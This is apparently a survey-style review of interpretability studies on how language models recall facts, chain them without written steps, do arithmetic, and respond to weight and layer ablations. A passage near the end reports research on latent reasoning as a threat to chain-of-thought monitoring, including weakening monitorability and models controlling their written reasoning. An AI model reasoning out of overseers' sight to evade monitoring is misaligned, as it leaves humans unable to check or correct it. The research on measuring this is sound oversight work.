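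### Routing and content

*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces recall through the layers at the last token position. It distinguishes content, such as the fact that Kenya is in Africa, from routing, which directs later layers to the right content. Parameter routing directs later layers to facts in the weights. Hidden-state routing selects among facts already in the residual stream, for example when a question names two countries and asks about the first.

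To isolate parameter routing, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B which continent Kenya is in, asked the same about China, and subtracted one residual stream from the other. They then removed the components that encoded the continents and one that encoded a choice between items in a prompt. The remaining direction distinguished the two requests. They deleted or reversed it in different layers and compared the damage with that from random changes of the same size. The table gives the layers, out of 36, at which each change first appeared.

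| Layer | What changes | Questions for which the stream favours the right continent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | The routing direction starts to grow stronger | 69.8% |
| 27 | Removing the continent content starts to harm the answer | |
| 28 | Altering the routing starts to harm the answer and later content | 96.9% |
| 33 | Content reaches its final level | 100% |

The routing direction distinguished the countries from the first layer, so a probe could have read it there, but changing it had no measurable effect on the answer until much later layers. Information about the continent emerged gradually while routing was still active. In this model, extraction seems to be spread over many layers.

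The direction is only part of whatever controls retrieval. Reversing it at layer 32 made the model prefer the other country's continent on 15 of 96 questions, while replacing the whole vector did so on all 96. Deleting the direction weakened the model's preference for the right answer but never made the model prefer the wrong one. In the main test, the deletion may have had no effect on later content. The experiment shows that researchers can steer recall with this direction, but not that the model needs it to form the content.

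Wei and colleagues also describe a handoff in which late layers depend less on routing but still depend on content. They found this in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models when they used a routing direction shared by all pairs of countries. But in Qwen, directions fitted to each pair separately still mattered in the late layers, so the handoff may depend on how researchers measure routing. There is less evidence for hidden-state routing. Only one version of Qwen, tested on capital cities, passed the strictest test, in which the researchers changed the selection and could still get either capital from the same altered state.

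In all three models, a change fitted to answers such as "Africa" also shifted answers such as "African", so the content itself was not tied to one word. When the model had to answer in made-up codes, the change worked for only one of 11 sets of codes. Elhelo and colleagues' separate sets of parts concern how a model retrieves a fact, while Wei and colleagues measured what was in the residual stream as the answer formed. The two findings are compatible because different parts could retrieve a fact for different tasks and still write it in a similar form.

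## How a model combines facts without writing out the steps

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a person recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop or two-step question, and it seems to require reasoning because neither fact answers it alone. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the facts. A model that has to reply at once must combine the facts within a single forward pass, unless it has learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from training text that often mentioned them together.

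### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the Texas step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million artificial units called features approximate the work of the MLP neurons. Few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature affected the others and the answer, and called the result an attribution graph. They removed its weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

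They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then together raised the score of "Austin". This resembles the sum through which Pythia-2.8B recalls a single fact, with Texas as the subject and "capital of" as the relation. The difference is that the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas".

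The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activity in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time, setting its activity to minus two times the normal value. Without any change, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. Suppressing the Dallas features also shut down the Texas features, and the most likely answers became the capitals of other states, Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely active, and the most likely answer became "Texas".

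The researchers then ran the model on similar prompts about other cities and recorded the features for the bridge entity. They activated these features during the Dallas prompt in place of the Texas features, which they suppressed.

| Features that replaced Texas | City in the other prompt | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
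| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the later layers can look up the capital of whatever place the features represent, because a model is unlikely to have learned any association between Dallas and Constantinople. The swaps that did not involve a US state needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

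The graph also contained a shortcut, a direct connection from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", so Haiku seems to reach the answer in two ways at once. During the California swap, the Dallas features stayed fully active, yet Haiku strongly favored "Sacramento", so the shortcut alone could not keep "Austin" as the top answer. But the researchers set the Texas features well below zero and the California features to double strength, which may have overwhelmed a shortcut that matters more under normal conditions.

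The Dallas prompt is also a hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their published examples existence proofs. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention heads move information from one position to another.

### How often models combine the facts

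Experiments on many questions give more mixed results. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted how often models could answer two single questions but not the question that combines them. In the GPT-3 family, larger models improved faster on the single questions than on the combined ones, so the rate of these failures did not fall. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that the failures vary widely by subject and test design.

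A wrong answer does not show which step failed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues tested the steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the one that links the two steps.

To test the first step, they translated the residual stream at the end of the song's description into words and measured how highly "Stevie Wonder" scored. They checked whether this score was higher than when the prompt named a different singer's song. To test the second step, they nudged the residual stream in the direction that raised the score. If the model uses the bridge entity, its answer should move closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

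If the changes had no systematic effect, a prompt would pass each test about half the time and both tests about a quarter of the time. For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts passed both. On average, though, the evidence was strong for the first step and moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step, but the researchers found no such trend for the second. Recalling the bridge entity and using it therefore seem to be different problems.

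These tests could not fully exclude shortcuts, since a model may have read about "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother in the same text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Sohee Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the steps.

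The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Signs of the bridge entity also appeared inside the models more often for the types of question they answered well. Such a large gap would be surprising if the models had a general skill of combining facts. It makes more sense if success depends on how a model has stored particular facts and whether it can retrieve them in time.

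### When the second fact comes too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied the timing in Llama and Pythia models using about 82,000 two-step questions, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. The models usually identified the bridge entity, John Lennon, in the early layers, and only then began retrieving the spouse. By then, the vector may already have passed the layers that hold the fact about Lennon's wife, and a transformer can't go back to them because it runs its layers in a fixed order.

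The researchers tested this explanation with back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. The early layers could then process a vector that already contained the bridge entity. In up to 66% of the cases a model had answered wrongly, at least one of these patches produced the right answer.

The 66% is an upper estimate of how much back-patching could help, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any of them worked, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. Back-patching also gives the model more computation, but it adds no new facts. In the successful cases, then, the model had the information it needed but did not use it in a single normal pass.

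Failures may also have causes other than lateness. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) summarizes another analysis, which traced errors to a conflict between several candidate answers that the higher layers had extracted. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow a fixed order across the layers. It tests this on problems with two to four steps and describes the process in terms of probabilities instead. If an answer can start to form before the bridge entity is clear, the model may be narrowing down several associations at once. Describing the process as "first Texas, then Austin" would then be a simplification, even where the bridge entity affects the answer.

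### Learning to combine facts

Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed how a two-step circuit can form during training. They trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, plus many conclusions that followed from pairs of those facts. The models soon memorized the training examples but learned to answer new two-step questions only after much more training, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

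The researchers then traced the circuit in an eight-layer model. The lower layers retrieved the first fact and produced the bridge entity, which the upper layers used to retrieve the second fact. This requires the upper layers to have their own copy of the second fact, even if the lower layers already store it.

This explains why the model could recall some facts but could not combine them, however long the training lasted. The researchers had taught it these facts individually but left them out of the two-step examples, so training never required a copy of them in the upper layers. When the researchers made the lower and upper layers share the same weights, so that both had access to the same facts, the model did much better at combining them.

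The same paper also covers a contrasting task, in which the model compared two entities, for example by age. The lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel, and the upper layers compared them. The model could also compare entities whose ages it had learned separately. The upper layers did not need a second copy of the facts, because comparing two numbers does not require a stored fact about either entity.

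Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a similar limit in full-sized language models. They trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, which the models could not have memorized earlier. When two linked facts appeared only in separate documents, the models could combine them in written reasoning but did no better than chance when answering directly. The models could answer directly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

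The models could also combine a made-up fact with a real one. For example, a model that learns that an invented person's favourite programming language is Python may be able to name the creator of that person's favourite language without writing out the steps. This fits the circuit in the small transformers, because ordinary training may have stored well-known facts about Python in layers that the second step can reach, while brief extra training does not do this for a new fact. This explanation is a guess, because Balesni and colleagues did not locate the facts inside the models. They also warn that artificial training setups can make models look less capable than they are.

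*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a related problem in personal assistants. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights, can teach the model facts about one user. The model then recalls those facts almost perfectly when asked directly, but is much less reliable when a question only implies them. The adapter lowered accuracy on indirect questions by an average of 13 points on a model without instruction training, but raised it by 9 to 22 points on four instruction-trained models. Li attributes the gains to the reasoning ability those models already had. Evidently, a model can recall a fact when asked directly and still fail to reason with it, though a stronger model can partly make up for this.

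### Recall in sequence

In the Dallas circuit and in the small transformers, the second step is also the recall of a fact. In the Dallas circuit, for example, the model recalls Texas and then recalls its capital. If this is how a model answers such questions, a large part of what looks like reasoning is recalling two facts in a row. Removing recall should therefore damage performance on these questions, and damage it more than performance on trivia, because a two-step question gives the model two chances to fail.

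A test of this prediction has to remove the right copy of each fact. Elhelo and colleagues found that direct and two-step questions largely involve different parts of the model, so an ablation aimed at direct recall could leave the second step of a two-step question intact. The result would look like a separation between knowledge and reasoning, when the ablation had removed one route to a fact and left another in place.

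Reasoning over statements in the prompt is different because the model doesn't need to recall the facts. To answer "Rex is a dop. Every dop is blue. What colour is Rex?", it needs to know some English but nothing about Rex or dops. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on such problems and traced how it solved them. Early layers found the linking idea in the prompt, and the model then used it to find the conclusion. Both steps looked up information in the prompt, so damage to the facts stored in MLP layers should affect this kind of reasoning much less.

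This difference affects how to interpret a double dissociation. Fartale and colleagues supplied facts in their reasoning prompts, which may be why disabling the "recall" components lowered reasoning performance by only 2%. If they had used questions like the one about Dallas, the same ablation might have harmed reasoning at least as much as recall. Both kinds of question would count as reasoning on most benchmarks.

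Still, latent reasoning can be hard even when the prompt supplies the facts. A November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* tests what may be the simplest case. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for one person's birth year. When the prompt stated that year directly, every model scored at least 99.1% on prompts without unrelated background text. When the model had to infer the year from another person's, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and only without background text.

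These models could find each statement in the prompt but had difficulty using the result of one lookup to start another. Guo and colleagues likewise found that existing language models often guessed among the possible conclusions when the prompt contained distracting statements, and became nearly perfect after a little extra training. A model can therefore have intact recall and still be unable to chain lookups, but this doesn't imply that separate parts of the model do the chaining. When the small transformers that Boshi Wang and colleagues studied failed to chain lookups, they were missing a second copy of a fact.

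### Latent reasoning in current models

The strongest models are now much better at combining facts without writing out the steps than the models in most of the circuit studies. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote new questions based on facts that models already know and required the models to answer immediately. One question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.)

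| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so latent reasoning does not improve with every release.

A two-step question requires the model to pass one intermediate answer to the next step, and a three-step question requires it to do so twice. If the models have learned all the facts and each transfer succeeds independently at the two-step rate, Gemini 3 Pro should get 36% of three-step questions right (0.60²) and Opus 4 about 10% (0.31²). The actual scores are only slightly lower. This fits the idea that the models fail mainly at passing on intermediate answers, though the two sets of questions may also differ in how familiar their facts are.

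The jump is larger in mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how hard a problem models could solve without writing any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results by 凤凰网科技, gives the difficulty as the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had got beyond about six minutes. The institute is interested in this ability because people overseeing a model cannot check reasoning it does not write down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

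The forty minutes a student needs don't show how many steps the model takes, because the student may spend most of that time searching for an approach that the model recalls at once from similar problems. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better knowledge of mathematics rather than longer chains of inference.

The ability seems to depend heavily on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, compared it with a measure called perplexity:

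perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)

A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to the architecture helped too. In the study, reinforcement learning could instead increase how well models control what they write in their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence and also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning.

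Knowledge also comes mostly from pretraining, so scores on latent reasoning could rise and fall with knowledge scores across models, while scores on written reasoning depend more on later training. A factor shared by trivia and two-step questions might therefore simply reflect the quality of pretraining. The correlation with perplexity also doesn't show how knowledge and latent reasoning are connected inside a model, because a model that has stored more facts will both predict text better and have more facts to combine.

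GPT-6 Astra's architecture may explain part of its lead. According to a press report that draganover cites, the model is a looped transformer, which passes the residual stream through the same layers more than once. A bridge entity that emerges late in the first pass could then reach the early layers in the next one, much as it did when Biran and colleagues moved vectors back by hand. In such a model, the same stored copy of a fact could serve as either step of a question, so ablating it would harm both direct recall and latent reasoning.

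## Arithmetic and fact recall share fragile weight directions

Circuit studies usually trace one kind of answer at a time. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed one kind of weight from a language model and tested a wide range of abilities in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text word for word. The edit did this, but it also damaged fact recall and arithmetic, while performance on most logic puzzles hardly changed.

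### Ranking weights by curvature

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The curvature of the loss in a given direction describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly in that direction. Computing the curvature for every combination of weights is impractical in a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

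They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g at its output, which measures how much a small change in each output would affect the loss. They then averaged two products over all the tokens:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. A shows which input patterns are common and strong, and G shows which output changes matter most to the loss. *AI Engram* (2026) lists the two assumptions behind K-FAC, neither of which is strictly true of a real model: that layers are independent of one another, and that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients.

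A and G each have a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and a number for each direction, its eigenvalue, that gives its strength. Call the directions of A vⱼ, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and those of G uᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair of directions defines one component of the weight matrix, which reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ. The matrix is the sum of all these components:

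W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature of component ij ≈ λᵢμⱼ

The researchers ranked the components by λᵢμⱼ, kept the highest until their products covered a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest. Suppose A has eigenvalues 7 and 3, and G has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four products are 21, 9, 7 and 3, which add up to 40. To cover 60% of the total, or 24, the edit keeps the first two components and deletes the other two.

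In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, the best settings kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking needs no examples of memorized text, but the researchers used some to choose the layers and the threshold.

### Why memorized text depends on flat directions

Deleting the flattest components to remove memorized text may seem to conflict with earlier studies, which found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. It is sharply curved because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, where the images a model copies have higher curvature than other images when memorization begins.

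Averaging over many texts reverses the ranking of directions by curvature. If one memorized text depends on a direction with a curvature of 100, and 999 other texts don't use it, its average curvature is 0.1. If all 1,000 texts use another direction, each with a curvature of 1, its average is 1. The first direction is a hundred times sharper for the memorized text but ten times flatter on average. Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions largely cancel in the average. "Diluted" is more accurate, because no text can contribute a negative value to this measure of curvature.

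The researchers checked that memorized text relies more on the flat directions, because a low average can also mean that many texts use a direction weakly. In layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did.

### What the edit damaged

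The table gives the share of its original score that OLMo-2 7B kept on a selection of tests.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Fact recall | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The researchers ran TriviaQA both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Editing the model lowered the score from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model could therefore still understand most questions and find the answer in a text, but it was worse at recalling the answer from its weights.

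After the edit, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. The original model then added the three numbers to get 260, while the edited model got 220. Some of the edited model's other solutions differed more from the original model's.

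The same division appears in BBH, the collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. It fell less, from 70.8% to 62.4%, on a task about whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, which also involves keeping count. Accuracy stayed at 40.4% on puzzles about the order of five objects.

Some of the apparent robustness of reasoning is uninformative because the original model was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. In one BBH task, the model has to track three, five or seven objects as people swap them. It scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% before the edit, and guessing would give about 33%, 20% and 14%. The ordering puzzles are better evidence, since the original score on five objects was about twice the 20% expected from guessing. A task about who is lying is also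 better evidence, since accuracy was 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after it.

The evidence that the edit improved reasoning is weak. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or by 12 questions if the task has 250. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model gave the right answer, False, despite grouping the terms in the wrong order and evaluating "False or not (True)" as True.

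Accuracy fell most on rare facts. On Relations, a set of factual questions grouped by type, accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original score, but it changed little on naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. This fits the dilution argument, because many texts mention the common facts, so their directions count for more in the average. However, the researchers ranked the question types by a rough indicator of frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Rare facts may also be easier to damage by any method, like the rare words that Shallice's patient couldn't read.

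### A comparison with similar overall damage

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Any edit this damaging might hurt arithmetic and recall. The researchers' comparison with BalancedSubnet helps test this, because that method raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6. BalancedSubnet is an existing method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to remove.

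| Test | Original | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

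BalancedSubnet did much less harm to TriviaQA, PopQA and arithmetic than removing flat directions did, so overall damage alone doesn't explain the losses from removing them. BalancedSubnet may have harmed recall on Relations, but the published Relations score seems to be in different units from the others. Deleting an equal number of directions at random would be a cleaner control, because BalancedSubnet damages the model in its own way and sometimes makes it repeat the word "measure" endlessly.

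The last two rows show the reverse pattern, with large losses under BalancedSubnet and small ones from removing flat directions. This is not a double dissociation between knowledge and reasoning, because judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible requires knowledge of sport, and ordering adjectives is mainly a matter of language. Neither edit did much harm to performance on Boolean expressions.

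### Narrowly used and widely shared weights

Removing the flat directions left the model with 83% of its TriviaQA score but only 66% of its score on GSM8K, a standard reasoning benchmark. If these directions were the part of the model behind a knowledge factor, removing them should have lowered TriviaQA scores far more than GSM8K scores.

The edit damaged the model's ability to calculate. Even on single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers, the model lost at least a quarter of its original score. Errors may also have added up on GSM8K, where each problem takes several calculations.

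Performance on calculation and recall dropped together, while performance on logic puzzles and reading answers from a source held up. This suggests a division between weights that serve a narrow range of inputs and weights that most inputs share. A word problem needs both kinds, since the model has to work out which numbers to combine and then combine them correctly. A GSM8K score doesn't separate the two, and neither would a reasoning factor based on such scores.

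The boundary may also depend on the test's format. On the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 33.1% on history questions and from 18.8% to 17.5% on law. The large losses in recall came from tests such as TriviaQA, in which the model has to produce the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues found that stored facts can be hard to retrieve and that answer options sometimes help, so the edit may have damaged retrieval more than storage. The edited layers are also well above the early layers that supply information about a subject in older models. Mathematics accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% even with answer options, probably because the model has to calculate an answer before it can choose one.

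### How models calculate

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with specialized directions that few other tasks use. Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, compares the memorized sums to the multiplication tables people rely on in its explainer *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. Studies of how models calculate provide evidence for both explanations.

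In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. MLP neurons in the middle and upper layers then raise the scores of possible answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to simple patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they make 158 the top answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

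In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several rules support each answer. For each operation, such as addition, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

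This process resembles fact recall in the key–value account of MLP layers, with number patterns as the keys and possible answers as the values. If OLMo-2 calculates in the same way, an edit that removes narrowly used directions should damage both arithmetic and fact recall. However, the rules are more general than memorized sums, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of different subtractions. Nikankin and colleagues also chose which types of rule to look for, so they may have missed structure that people don't easily recognize.

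Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of partial answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table and gives 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its output describes the school method of carrying the one.

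In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more orderly structure in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They described the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each T works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 falls on 6 and 59 falls on 9. Moving nine hours forward from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. That digit, the sum's positions on the other clocks and its approximate size are together enough to identify 95.

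The description uses only nine values for each number, one for size and two for each clock. Even so, patching the fitted vectors into GPT-J restored the right answer almost as well as patching in the model's real vectors. Removing the clock and size directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly build the vector for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the layers combine the two numbers, and accept that the clock method may be one of several.

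The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one part of a ten-hour clock. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, and they fall into groups that match clocks of different lengths. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

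The same neurons also help answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". These neurons therefore carry out a general procedure rather than retrieve memorized answers.

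A direction can look flat because it helps store something that only a few texts mention, or because it belongs to a general procedure that ordinary text rarely requires. Addition could be such a procedure if only a small share of the 20 million tokens involved a sum. Merullo and colleagues say that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Nobody has shown that the directions they removed from OLMo-2 contain addition neurons like those in Llama.

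Measuring the curvature again on text full of sums could show whether OLMo-2 adds with a general procedure or has memorized sums one by one. If it uses a general procedure, many texts in the new sample would use the same directions, so those directions would no longer look flat and the edit would leave them in place. If it has memorized the sums, each would still depend on directions that few texts use, and arithmetic accuracy should drop as before.

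### Replication and a missing double dissociation

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, provide a partial replication. They calculated the curvature of each layer exactly, which is possible only in small networks, instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. When they kept just the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on ordinary pictures but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no such edit lowered accuracy on one set of images while sparing the other.

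The choice of data for measuring curvature also affected the results. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. In one late layer, the memorized labels were easier to separate when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures than when they measured it on all the pictures. This makes it more plausible that a different sample of text would change which abilities the edit damages in a language model. But pictures with wrong labels contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportions, so the dilution argument may not explain every case.

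Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. With long training, the transformers memorized the training problems and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions in a middle MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new problems but reduced performance on the memorized ones. The same edit to the attention layer only made performance worse. None of these experiments involved factual recall or arithmetic, so the evidence that those two abilities decline together still comes from only one model, OLMo-2 7B.

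Even in that model, Merullo and colleagues found only a single dissociation. Their edit harms recall and arithmetic more than logic, but they didn't find one that harms logic and spares the other two. Deleting the sharpest directions probably wouldn't do so either. Those directions are sharp because the model uses them to process most texts, including trivia questions, which it also has to understand and answer. Ranking weights by how widely the model uses them across inputs can show that logic puzzles need few specialized weights, but it can't identify weights used only for reasoning.

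## Removing layers, heads and neurons

Merullo and colleagues deleted weights in three layers of one model and damaged both recall and arithmetic. Other researchers remove parts that are easier to name, such as a whole layer, an attention head or a set of neurons. Several of them describe knowledge as being in a model's early layers and reasoning in its late ones. Yang and colleagues interpreted their comparison of fast and slow answers the same way, though they didn't remove any parts of the model.

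Earlier analyses suggested that a model's late layers add little new information. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and others, 2024) as one of these analyses. Some developers delete late layers to make models smaller. If a model loses almost nothing without them, it can hardly do its reasoning there, unless the tests failed to detect the damage.

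### One layer at a time

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time, so that the residual stream skipped it, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Test | Task | Most damaging layers to remove | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | Early | 30 points |
| Key–value retrieval | Find the value paired with a key | First few | 80 points |
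| MathQA | Choose the answer to a mathematics problem | Early and some middle | 6 points |
| GSM8K | Write out a solution | Early and middle | 60 points or more |

The paper's abstract places knowledge and retrieval in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones, but the GSM8K result does not fit. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, and its GSM8K score dropped sharply when the researchers removed layer 6 (early), layer 23 (about two thirds of the way up) or layer 35 (the last). They conclude from this that step-by-step reasoning depends mainly on early and middle layers. But after another GSM8K test of the same model, with eight worked examples in the prompt, they stressed middle and deep layers.

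The knowledge tests are weak too. HellaSwag tests plausibility, and key–value tests normally list the pairs in the prompt, so neither requires much recall of facts. In a more useful comparison, the model answered science questions with and without supporting evidence. Providing the evidence reduced the harm from removing almost any layer, especially middle and deep ones. This suggests that those layers normally help the model supply the facts itself, so recall is not confined to early layers. Geva and colleagues likewise traced the extraction of facts to attention heads in the upper layers.

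### Choosing an answer and writing one

The scoring method matters at least as much as the subject of the questions. In likelihood scoring, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, and the model writes nothing. In generation, the model writes its answer token by token, with the layer missing at every token.

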